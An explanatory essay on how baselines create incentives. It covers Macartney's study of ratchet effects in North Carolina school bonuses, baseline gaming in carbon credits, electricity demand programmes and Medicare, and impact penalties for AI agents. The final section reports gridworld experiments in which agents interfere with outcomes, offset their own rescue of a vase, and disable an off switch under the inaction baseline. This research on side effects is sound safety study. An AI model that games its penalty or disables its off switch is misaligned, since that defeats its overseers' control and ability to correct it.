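When α is 1, the scheme pays for simple gains over last year, and the worker produces almost nothing. When δ is 0, she ignores the future, perhaps because she is about to retire, and the ratchet has no effect on her.

The employer could restore output to 10 by raising b to about 35.7. But a worker in her final year would then produce 35.7, even if each unit were worth only 10 to the employer. A single rate of pay can't correct the incentives of workers who expect to stay for different lengths of time.

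The model is hard to test because it predicts that everyone holds back by the same amount every year, and low effort could equally result from some other flaw in the targets' design. To test it, a researcher needs to compare people who do the same job under the same scheme but expect to remain under it for different lengths of time.

### Why a school's last grade matters

Macartney found such a difference in North Carolina. From 1996–97 the state paid the principal and every teacher a $750 bonus if their school's test scores beat a growth target, and $1,500 if the scores also beat a target 10 percent higher. The larger bonus was about 5 percent of a typical salary. The targets covered grades three to eight and depended on the same pupils' scores from the year before.

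A K-5 school teaches children from kindergarten to fifth grade, and a K-8 school keeps them until eighth. If fifth-graders do well at a K-8 school, the same school faces a higher target for them in sixth grade. If they do well at a K-5 school, the higher target falls on the school they move to. The ratchet should therefore reduce teaching effort in fifth grade at K-8 schools but not at K-5 schools.

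Schools also differ from Weitzman's worker because learning lasts. A child who learns more in fourth grade starts fifth grade ahead, which helps the school to meet the higher target. Macartney writes γ for the share of a score gain that carries over into the next year. An extra point this year then raises next year's target by α and next year's score by γ, so only the difference, α − γ, counts against the school. In a simplified version of the scheme that pays for every point, effort in a grade is

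(b ÷ d) × [1 − δ(α − γ)(1 + δγ + (δγ)² + …)]

where d sets how quickly effort becomes costly, and the last bracket has one term for each later grade that the pupils will spend at the school. With invented values of b ÷ d = 10, α = 0.9, γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the formula gives:

| | Effort at K-5 school | Effort at K-8 school | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 7.07 | 5.62 | 1.45 |
| Fourth grade | 8.20 | 5.90 | 2.30 |
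| Fifth grade | 10.00 | 6.35 | 3.65 |

When α exceeds γ, the model predicts that K-5 schools will do better in every grade that the two types share, and that their lead will grow as fifth grade approaches.

### Three differences

Before the reform, 94 percent of K-8 schools were in small towns or rural areas, compared with 46 percent of K-5 schools, so a direct comparison of their fifth-grade scores would be misleading. Macartney instead compared how scores changed from before the reform to after it, using data from 1994 to 2005. The full sample had 849 K-5 schools and 97 K-8 schools. The table shows the changes in points on the state's test scale, adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, the schools' locations and teachers' licensing exam scores.

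| | Change at K-5 schools | Change at K-8 schools | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 6.79 | 6.74 | 0.04 |
| Fourth grade | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| Fifth grade | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |

The last column contains ordinary difference-in-differences estimates. They would be wrong if, for example, rural economies had declined after 1996 and held back children at K-8 schools. Macartney's preferred estimate subtracts the fourth-grade estimate from the fifth-grade estimate (1.46 − 0.47 = 0.99). This triple difference removes anything that affected both grades equally. It assumes that, without the ratchet, the gap between the two types of school would have changed by the same amount in both grades.

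It also considers another reason fifth-grade effort might be weaker at K-8 schools. Their bonuses depended on six tested grades, compared with only three at K-5 schools, so an extra point in fifth grade counted for less. This could weaken effort even without a ratchet, but it should do so in fourth grade too.

The triple difference is 0.80 to 0.99 points, depending on the adjustments, or 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores. Macartney compares this with earlier estimates that differences between teachers account for 8 to 15 percent. A similar comparison with K-6 schools gives 3.9 to 5.6 percent after adjustment, but the unadjusted figure is small and statistically insignificant.

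The effect is far weaker than the 72 percent cut in the numerical example of Weitzman's model. Fifth-grade scores at K-8 schools still rose by 7.31 points after the reform, although some of that rise may have had other causes. But the triple difference probably understates how much effort schools held back, because it subtracts whatever K-8 schools held back in fourth grade and excludes any restraint common to both types of school.

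### What could undermine the result

Some schools changed their grade span during the study, and weak K-8 schools may have been more likely to do so. When Macartney kept only schools that never changed, the triple difference rose to between 1.43 and 1.66 points. This supports his case, but part of the larger figure arises because K-5 schools in this sample gained slightly less than K-8 schools in third and fourth grade, whereas the model predicts they should gain more. Neither shortfall is statistically significant. The predicted widening between third and fourth grade is also too small to distinguish from zero, so the support for the model comes almost entirely from fifth grade.

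Macartney tested whether the result came from families moving in ways that favoured fifth grade at K-5 schools. He repeated the triple difference with parents' education and eligibility for free lunches in place of test scores and found nothing significant. Later policies could also explain the result, such as the requirement from 2001 that fifth-graders reach a set standard to move up a grade. But among schools with a stable grade span, the triple difference was already 1.59 points in 1997–99.

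He also tested false start years for the reform. The estimate was largest for the true year, at 1.66 points, compared with 1.08 for a start one year earlier and 0.99 for one year later. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.5, so the comparison only roughly confirms the timing.

The data are weakest just before the reform. Fifth-grade scores for 1996 were missing, so Macartney recovered them from the same pupils' records the next year. For pupils who had moved to a middle school, he had to approximate the characteristics of their elementary school.

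As with English infant schools, a gap between two groups with different incentives doesn't show which group is behaving badly. Macartney models K-5 schools' fifth-grade effort as undistorted and its effects as lasting. But a K-5 school can drill its fifth-graders in test technique and leave the next school to meet the higher target after the gains fade. A K-8 school has to meet that target itself, so it has less reason to drill. Some of the gap may therefore reflect short-lived gains at K-5 schools rather than lost learning at K-8 schools. Following the pupils through sixth and seventh grade would help show how much of the K-5 advantage lasted.

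Children's baseline was a test at the start of third grade, and the bonus gave schools no credit for good results on it. After the reform, scores rose in every grade that counted towards the bonus but hardly moved on this test. Schools may have avoided raising the baseline, which would fit the theory, or they may just have neglected work that earned them nothing.

### Effort or reassignment

Principals could produce the same gap by putting their best teachers in the last grade, without anyone reducing their effort. Principals in Miami-Dade did something similar, moving stronger teachers into the tested grades. To separate the two explanations, Macartney looked only at schools with a stable grade span and divided teachers into those who had changed grade since the reform and those who had not.

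| | Contribution to the triple difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Teachers who had not changed grade | 0.71 |
| Teachers who had changed grade | 0.70 |
| Total | 1.41 |

He attributes all of the first figure to effort, because reassignment can't explain it. The second combines reassignment with whatever effort those teachers held back. On this reasoning, effort accounts for at least half of the total and probably more. But both figures are imprecise, and each is significant only at the 10 percent level.

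There is also some direct evidence of reassignment. Among teachers in K-5 schools with up to 12 years' experience who changed grade between 1997 and 1998, the better ones moved up by about 0.27 of a grade relative to the others. There was no clear difference between better and worse teachers overall, perhaps because more senior teachers were harder to move.

"Effort" here is a label for what remains, because the study has no direct measure of how hard anyone worked. Macartney found no significant change in class sizes that could explain the result, but new materials, classroom assistants or extra test practice in fifth grade would all count as effort. The ratchet could produce any of these, so the label matters less for whether the effect exists than for how to remedy it, since a rule against moving teachers between grades would leave at least half of the problem in place.

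### Committing to targets in advance

The ratchet disappears from Weitzman's model if the employer sets future targets in advance and never revises them in response to output. The worker then keeps everything she earns from an extra unit and produces 10. Committing to a formula isn't enough. North Carolina calculated its coefficients from 1993 and 1994 scores and kept nearly all of them fixed until 2005, but targets still rose when pupils did well because the formula included the previous year's scores.

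A permanent promise not to raise the target is hard to believe. If the employer froze the worker's target at 2.24, she would produce 10 and earn 77.6 a year, up from 5.6. Her employer would then be tempted to raise the target, and if she expected that, she would hold back from the start. A promise for a limited period is more credible, but the result depends on how the employer sets the next target. The table uses the same numbers as before, with α = 0.8 and δ = 0.9.

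| How the target changes | Yearly output | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, from last year's output | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Every five years, from output in the fifth year | 10 for four years, then 0 | 8 |
| Every five years, from average output over the five years | Falls from 6.1 to 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Never | 10 | 10 |

If the employer promises to keep the target fixed for five years and then resets it based on the fifth year's output, the worker can work hard for four years without raising her later targets. In the fifth year, each unit would raise her next five targets, so she stops work. Basing the new target on the five-year average prevents this collapse, but it gives her some reason to hold back every year and lowers total output. An employer that cares most about total output should prefer the single review year, unless it can't do without output for a year, as with a school or a hospital.

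Fixed targets also don't adjust for how well prepared each new group of pupils is. Macartney instead proposes keeping last year's score in the formula but lowering its coefficient from α to γ. An extra point of learning then raises next year's target only as much as it raises next year's score, so the school has no reason to hold back. He warns that a lower target can weaken the incentive when the bonus is all or nothing, because a school that is sure to meet it gains little from trying harder.

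The right coefficient may also differ from the one that predicts best. Suppose a teacher's effect on scores fades faster than lasting differences between pupils. A regression of this year's scores on last year's reflects both, so it gives a coefficient above γ. The most accurate baseline would then lower measured value added in the year after good teaching.

England's entry test avoids this by setting each pupil's baseline once. Nothing a primary school teaches after the first few weeks can raise that pupil's target, so the school has no reason to hold back for the next seven years. The temptation is concentrated in the weeks of the test, much as the worker's was in her review year. Early baselines are also less accurate. FFT Education Datalab found that assessments at age 7 accounted for 57 to 60 percent of the variation in results at age 11, and that two earlier assessments, from reception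 and the following year, accounted for less.

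## Payments for reductions below a baseline in emissions, electricity and health care

A school scored on progress gains from a low starting point. A factory that earns money for polluting less gains from a high one, and so does a paper mill that earns money for using less electricity. Their payments follow the same formula:

payment = price × (baseline − actual)

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees US wholesale electricity markets. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) on the Rumford Paper Company gives the example of a customer with a baseline of 90 megawatts who takes 87 from the grid, a reduction of 3. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the customer earns $150 an hour. It would earn the same by taking 90 and raising the baseline to 93.

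A customer may need to raise the baseline only once, whereas cutting use has a cost every hour. Suppose raising the baseline takes m days and costs k a day for each extra unit, and each unit then earns p a day for n days. Raising it is profitable whenever np is greater than mk. With a 5-day measuring period and 130 days of payments, it is profitable even when the daily cost is 25 times the daily payment.

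### Waste gases worth more than the product

Some chemical plants produce HFC-23 as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 and another industrial gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under Joint Implementation, a scheme in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, plants could earn credits by destroying these gases, and each credit allowed its buyer to emit the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. The baseline was in effect the amount of waste gas a plant produced, because the scheme assumed the plant would otherwise have released it all. A plant that produced and destroyed an extra tonne of gas therefore raised its baseline by a tonne without changing its actual emissions.

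Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a 2015 study of Russian plants by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. Before the HaloPolymer plant in Perm could earn credits, it produced waste SF6 equal to 2 percent of its useful SF6. From 2008 to 2010, the figure was 16.9 percent. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits. The extra gas did no direct harm if the plants destroyed all of it, but the credits let other companies emit up to 33 million tonnes without any matching cut.

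The timing strongly suggests that the credits caused the increase. Waste rose without a matching rise in useful output. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three Russian projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and raised gas production to unprecedented levels. But production data cannot show what the managers intended. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says the researchers can't prove fraud, and a Russian carbon-project expert disputes their findings.

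Plants in developing countries had behaved similarly under another Kyoto scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism. Schneider's earlier article, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when destroying it earned no credits. Plants could profit from the credits because destruction cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

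The same article describes a more favourable study by the research institute Resources for the Future. According to the study, some plants increased refrigerant production between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. In that case they would not have raised total emissions, but each plant would still have profited from raising its own baseline.

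One solution is to cap the waste that can earn credits at a fixed share of useful output. With a 2 percent cap, the Perm plant would have gained nothing from its extra 149 tonnes. Better supervision would also have helped. Host countries could choose whether to ask for international oversight, and only 3 percent of Joint Implementation credits came from projects that had it. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

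False credits also arose without deliberate overproduction. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) estimated that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts. Of the six largest project types, only the one that cut nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants had high environmental integrity overall.

### A paper mill's five-day baseline

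Grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity at busy times. In 2007, New England's operator set a new participant's baseline at the participant's average draw from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over five business days. The baseline then moved with the customer's actual use, excluding days on which the operator had accepted an offer to cut demand. Without this exclusion, every genuine cut would have lowered the baseline and reduced later payments, another ratchet effect. But the exclusion also allowed a customer whose offers were always accepted to keep its first baseline indefinitely.

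Rumford's mill in Maine needed about 95 megawatts and generated nearly all of it on site. On a consultant's advice, the company turned its generator down only during the hours used to set its baseline, over five days, and drew 30 to 45 megawatts from the grid. It drew 5 to 10 megawatts outside those hours. Rumford expected the extra electricity to cost $120,000.

It then ran the generator as usual and offered a reduction almost every weekday at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator nearly always accepted. The first day's payment was $36,193, and at that rate Rumford's 85 percent share would cover the $120,000 in four days. By February 2008 the operator had paid $3.34 million.

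Rumford accepted these facts, including that it never reduced consumption in response to the programme, but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return $2.84 million and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the company was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, of which only $200,000 was for the penalty.

FERC did find that the consultant, Richard Silkman, had committed fraud. He argued that no rule specified how a mill should run its generator during the baseline period, and that a mill whose purchases varied from hour to hour had no "normal" level. In FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the commissioners replied that cutting generation only during the baseline hours lost money and served no legitimate purpose. Their answer is convincing, because it is hard to think of a reason other than inflating the baseline to start buying expensive power just before 7 a.m.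 and stop at 6 p.m. on exactly those five days.

FERC fined Silkman $1.25 million and said its order made no findings about Rumford. He had chosen to have the commissioners assess the penalty without a hearing before an administrative judge. In 2020 he settled for $600,000, according to FERC's list of penalties.

FERC's enforcement staff accused a second Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, of inflating its baseline in the same way. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records that Lincoln agreed to a $5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

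To address this, the grid operator linked the minimum offer price to fuel prices. In February 2008 the minimum jumped from $50 to $121 within days, and Rumford stopped making offers. With a higher minimum, some offers fail, and on those days the customer's real use brings the baseline back towards its normal level. This limits how long an inflated baseline lasts, but a customer can still inflate it at the start.

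### The lights at Camden Yards

PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Baltimore, paid customers to cut demand in emergencies. One permitted method used a much more recent baseline, the customer's use in the two hours before the emergency. Recent use is often a good guide to what a customer would have used next. But customers could receive two hours' notice of an emergency, so they could raise their baseline by using more electricity during those two hours.

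FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns Enerwise, which enrolled customers in the scheme, including Camden Yards, the Baltimore Orioles' baseball stadium. Stadium staff testified that in May 2009 Enerwise told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events. Before a test that August, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then shut them down 15 minutes before the test began. They also used more electricity before three real emergencies in 2010. On 24 September that year, witnesses saw the lights come on when the Orioles had no home game.

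The lights earned nobody extra money. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area exceeded their combined commitment by more than the lights contributed. In 2010 PJM noticed the unusual electricity use and chose another baseline, under which the stadium still met its commitment. The $20,726 plus interest that Enerwise had to return was for a second generator, which the stadium could not reliably run alongside the first. Enerwise had sent an engineer to bypass a sensor so that both would work during the test. The company agreed to a $780,000 penalty and accepted the facts, but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

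Grid operators have since tightened their testing. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) describes rules that took effect in July 2025 at MISO, which runs another large American grid. MISO argued that standard tests would prevent fraudulent registrations and ensure that customers could deliver the cuts they promised. But as Camden Yards shows, a scheduled test measures only what a customer can do on a day it has prepared for.

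A much larger case involved savings that would have happened anyway. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and give up $410 million in profits. FERC (2026) found that the company had paid retailers and manufacturers tiny sums for sales data, then claimed credit for energy savings it had done nothing to cause. By that finding, the company contributed nothing to the savings, however accurately it measured them.

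The company denies wrongdoing. Sorg (2026) reports in *Feds Fine Durham-Based Energy Efficiency Company $722 Million* that FERC must prove its case again in federal court to collect the money. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* still listed the penalty as pending in late 2026.

### Forecasts of lost forest

Forest projects sell carbon credits for preventing deforestation. Their baseline is a forecast of how much forest would disappear without the projects. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, most projects derive this forecast from past deforestation in a region.

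In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation* (2023), Thales West and colleagues compared such forecasts with later deforestation in similar places without projects, combining several places to match each site. They examined 26 projects in South America, Africa and Southeast Asia and focused on 18 with enough public information about their baselines, according to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than claimed.

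Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 2,000 hectares a year. It loses 400, while matched areas of the same size lose 500. The developer claims to have saved 1,600 hectares a year, but the comparison supports only 100.

A developer can get a forecast of 2,000 without clearing any forest, by choosing which past years to base it on. The region may have lost forest at that rate over the past ten years but at only half that rate over the past three. Either period is defensible, and the longer one earns the developer more money. The developer could also raise the forecast by clearing forest before the project began, but the gap between forecasts and later losses is not evidence that anyone did so.

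The gap could have arisen even if developers did not deliberately choose high forecasts. Falling crop prices or stricter law enforcement may have reduced deforestation across a region after an honest forecast. Developers also have less reason to start a project when the forecast is low, because they will have few credits to sell. The projects that go ahead may therefore have forecasts that are too high on average, even if the forecasts for all potential projects are right on average.

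Verra, which certifies many of these projects, hosts a reply, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), that describes the study's conclusions as unreliable. One complaint is that the study covered only 24 of the 93 projects in Verra's registry, two fewer than the 26 it claimed to have analysed. That is a reason for caution in applying the conclusions to the other projects, but it doesn't make the forecasts that the study checked any more accurate.

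More seriously, developers may choose forests that face an unrecorded threat, such as a planned road. The matched areas will then lose less forest than the project site would have lost without the project, so the comparison will understate the project's benefit. Finding out whether this has happened would require evidence about the threats to each site. In November 2023 Verra introduced a method that takes much of the choice of baseline away from developers. It estimates expected deforestation across a whole jurisdiction and allocates it among projects according to risk.

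### Medicare's shared savings

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays groups of doctors and hospitals to reduce spending on their patients. If a group spends sufficiently less than its benchmark and meets quality standards, it keeps a share of the difference. Medicare bases the benchmark on spending on the group's patients in the three years before its agreement, and adjusts it for their health, regional spending and rising costs. When an agreement ends, usually after five years, Medicare calculates a new benchmark from the latest three years.

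This reset penalises earlier savings. Suppose a group's patients would each cost $10,000 a year without special effort. The group permanently cuts this to $9,500 and keeps half of any measured saving. The table leaves out inflation, the regional adjustment and the minimum saving required for a payment.

| | Benchmark | Measured saving | Yearly payment per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | $10,000 | $500 | $250 |
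| Second agreement, full reset | $9,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Second agreement, half of earlier savings returned | $9,750 | $250 | $125 |
| Third agreement, half returned again | $9,625 | $125 | $62.50 |

The true saving is $500 in every row. After a full reset, the group must make further cuts to earn anything, although its patients still cost less than they otherwise would.

A temporary saving can lose the group money. If the group earns a half share and saves an extra dollar per patient in each of the last three years of an agreement, it receives $1.50 per patient. The next benchmark is then a dollar lower for five years, so the group loses $2.50 if it still earns a half share. It would therefore do better to delay the saving. This is the ratchet effect that Macartney tested for in North Carolina's schools.

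For agreements that start in 2024 or later, Medicare returns half of a group's average savings from the previous three years, up to a cap. In the example, the temporary saving now lowers the next benchmark by only 50 cents, so the saving costs the group $1.25 and leaves it 25 cents better off. The reward for a permanent saving still halves with each new agreement, as the table shows. If a group qualifies for a higher benchmark because it spends less than its region, it receives the larger of the two adjustments, not both.

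Medicare also changed how benchmarks grow during an agreement. The yearly update partly follows regional spending, so a group that treats many of a region's patients reduces its own update when it saves money. Medicare now bases a third of the update on growth it projects in advance, which the group cannot affect.

The benchmark is also adjusted for patients' health, so it can rise when doctors record more diagnoses, even if patients are no sicker, much as recording more risk factors raised the number of deaths expected among surgeons' patients. Medicare limits this increase. The rules give groups an incentive to delay savings and record more illness, but this isn't evidence that any particular group did either.

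### The world, the record and the estimate

These agents raised their baselines, or could have, in different ways. Some changed the thing being measured, some misreported their part in it, and others benefited from a choice between estimates.

| Agent | What changed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian chemical plants | The world: they made more waste gas | Waste per tonne of product before and after crediting |
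| Rumford Paper | The world, for five days | Generator use inside and outside the baseline hours |
| Camden Yards | The world, for a few hours before each event | Use on similar days without an event |
| American Efficient, according to FERC | The record: it claimed savings that others caused | Evidence of what buyers would have done without the company |
| Forest developers | The estimate: their forecasts exceeded later losses in matched areas | Losses in similar forests without projects |
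| Medicare groups, if they respond to the incentives | The world, by delaying savings, or the record, by adding diagnoses | Spending before a reset, and independent checks of diagnoses |

More accurate meters would not have caught Rumford or the stadium, because both used the electricity that the meters recorded. But they used more than they would have on an ordinary day, which misled the grid operators about their normal demand. Using extra electricity to raise a baseline can also waste resources that a false entry in a database would not. Rumford bought power that it could have generated more cheaply, and the stadium added demand shortly before the grid ran short.

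Manipulating a baseline by changing real operations leaves a pattern over time, such as a generator that slows down at 7 a.m. and recovers at 6 p.m., but a favourable forecast leaves no such pattern. A developer who predicts heavy deforestation may have chosen the most profitable estimate, made an honest mistake or seen a real threat that later receded. One forecast rarely shows which, so an auditor has to compare many forecasts from the same developer or method to see whether they usually err in the developer's financial favour.

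## Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction in AI impact penalties

An AI agent with an impact penalty loses reward for moving away from its baseline, whereas a paper mill in a demand-reduction scheme earns money for doing so. The penalty at each step depends on the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, which is roughly how the world would look without the agent's actions. Designers use the penalty to stop the agent from damaging things that nobody thought to mention in its instructions.

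*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the problem with a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A designer who foresees this can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but would then need separate penalties for damaging lamps, laptops and anything else in its way. The paper suggests penalising changes to the environment in general.

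Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper that they revised in 2019, write the agent's total reward as

r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban on all irreversible changes would stop it from cooking. A penalty allows such changes when the reward is large enough. Suppose making the omelette gives a reward of 50, and breaking either the eggs or a vase carries a penalty of 10. The agent will break the eggs, but it won't break a vase to save time worth 1.

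The designer chooses d and s′ separately, and a bad choice of either can give the agent a reason to do harm.

### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, it equals γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get from x to y, where γ is 1 or slightly less, and zero if the agent can never get there. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′). Its flaw is that every irreversible change brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has to break one vase to do its job can break a hundred more with no added penalty.

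Relative reachability instead measures how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x

Suppose a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which it is intact, which is half of all states, so d is 0.5. Breaking both rules out three-quarters, so d is 0.75. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room of ten, breaking the last would add only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to the states people value.

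Attainable utility, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed, replaces states with a set of possible goals:

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ number of goals) × Σ |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|, summed over all goals g

V_g(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s when pursuing goal g. Suppose there are two goals, arranging flowers in the vase and reaching the kitchen, each worth 1. Breaking the vase makes the first impossible and doesn't affect the second, so d is again 0.5. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalises the agent for gaining abilities, for example by finding the key to a safe. Relative reachability penalises only losses, although a designer can apply either rule to either measure.

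### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Like scoring a teacher against her pupils' September results, it fails because things change anyway. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The agent has to cross the room while a dish travels along the belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and is penalised as if it had caused the loss. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is an example of interference, in which an agent prevents changes it did not cause in order to avoid a penalty.

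The inaction baseline removes that incentive. The designer simulates what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, and compares the actual world with that simulation. The customer eats the sushi in the simulation too, so the agent is not penalized for it.

But the inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another of the paper's examples, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it falls off. The agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting it off the belt. Since the vase breaks in the simulation of inaction, a rescued vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can therefore collect the reward, then avoid further penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

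Suppose the episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent receives a penalty of β for every step in which its vase differs in condition or place from the simulated one. The agent lifts the vase off at step 3. If it puts the vase back at step 4, the vase breaks at step 8, by which time the simulated vase has broken too.

| | Steps with a penalty | Total reward if β = 1 | Total reward if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
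| Leaves the vase safe | 18 | 32 | 48.2 |
| Puts the vase back | 5 | 45 | 49.5 |

A smaller β narrows the gap but can't close it, because putting the vase back costs the agent none of its task reward.

The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the customer eats it whether or not the agent takes its last action.

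A direct comparison with this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so there is no damage to penalise. When the vase breaks later, it would have broken even without the agent's latest action. The designer therefore simulates two futures, called inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing more. One starts from the current state and the other from the baseline state.

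Turner and his co-authors compared the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over every later step and give distant steps less weight:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₂, for example, is the value of the simulated state two steps ahead. Suppose an intact vase counts as 1, a broken one counts as 0, and γ is 0.99. If the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the rollout value is 0.02 instead of 1, and the penalty is 0.98. If the belt is longer and the vase breaks after 100 steps, the penalty is only 0.37 for the same broken vase.

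### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then followed what it had learned for another 1,000. They used a perfect model of the environment to calculate the results of doing nothing.

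The researchers scored behaviour from 0 (undesired, such as taking the sushi) to 1 (the best possible) and averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the value that scored highest. The table shows results with γ at 0.99 and a penalty only for losses.

| Environment and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
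|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, relative reachability | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase on the belt, relative reachability | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Box, relative reachability | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Box, unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The box environment comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small safety tests. The agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. Both pushes are irreversible, because even after moving the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shortest route.

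Attainable utility gave much the same results as relative reachability. The stepwise baseline passed all three tests, but so did relative reachability with the inaction baseline when γ was 1 and only losses counted. That version does not penalize changes the agent can reverse, so rescuing the vase creates no penalty for the agent to escape. The drawback is that it also does not penalize any mess the agent could eventually be made to clean up.

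The scores of 0 are more informative than the scores near 1. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, so the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. No value of β could have helped, because interfering and offsetting did not reduce the agent's task reward, so even a tiny penalty was enough to make the agent choose them. A score near 1 shows only that some value of β works, and the researchers found that value by checking how well the agent actually behaved.

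A designer without such a check may struggle to set β. The usual advice is to start with a high β and reduce it until the agent does its job. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer misses it and goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. The do-nothing extreme is easy to reach. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with penalties, reports zero success on every seed when agents were given a penalty but no reward for results.

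Krakovna and colleagues also gave the agent a chance to disable its off switch. It never did so with the starting-state baseline, but with the inaction baseline it disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses. This is probably because the idle agent in the simulation gets switched off, so an agent that stays on has lost nothing by comparison. Penalising gains as well as losses prevented this, but it can discourage an agent from making useful changes.

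These experiments were a proof of concept in worlds small enough for a computer to compare every pair of states. They included no task in which the agent has to start something harmful and then stop it.

### Undoing harm already under way

The stepwise baseline removes every kind of offsetting, including the good kinds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The table shows the total penalty if the vase counts for 10 and everything else for 0.

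| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, penalising only losses | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction, penalising any difference | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction since the start, compared at the end | 10 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty of 10 for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it will then stand still while the wind blows in and breaks the vase. After that, a broken vase is the default. Closing the door would save the vase, but it takes time and wouldn't cancel the earlier penalty. If the measure penalizes any difference from the default, saving the vase adds another 10. The inaction baseline compares the house with one in which the door never opened, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

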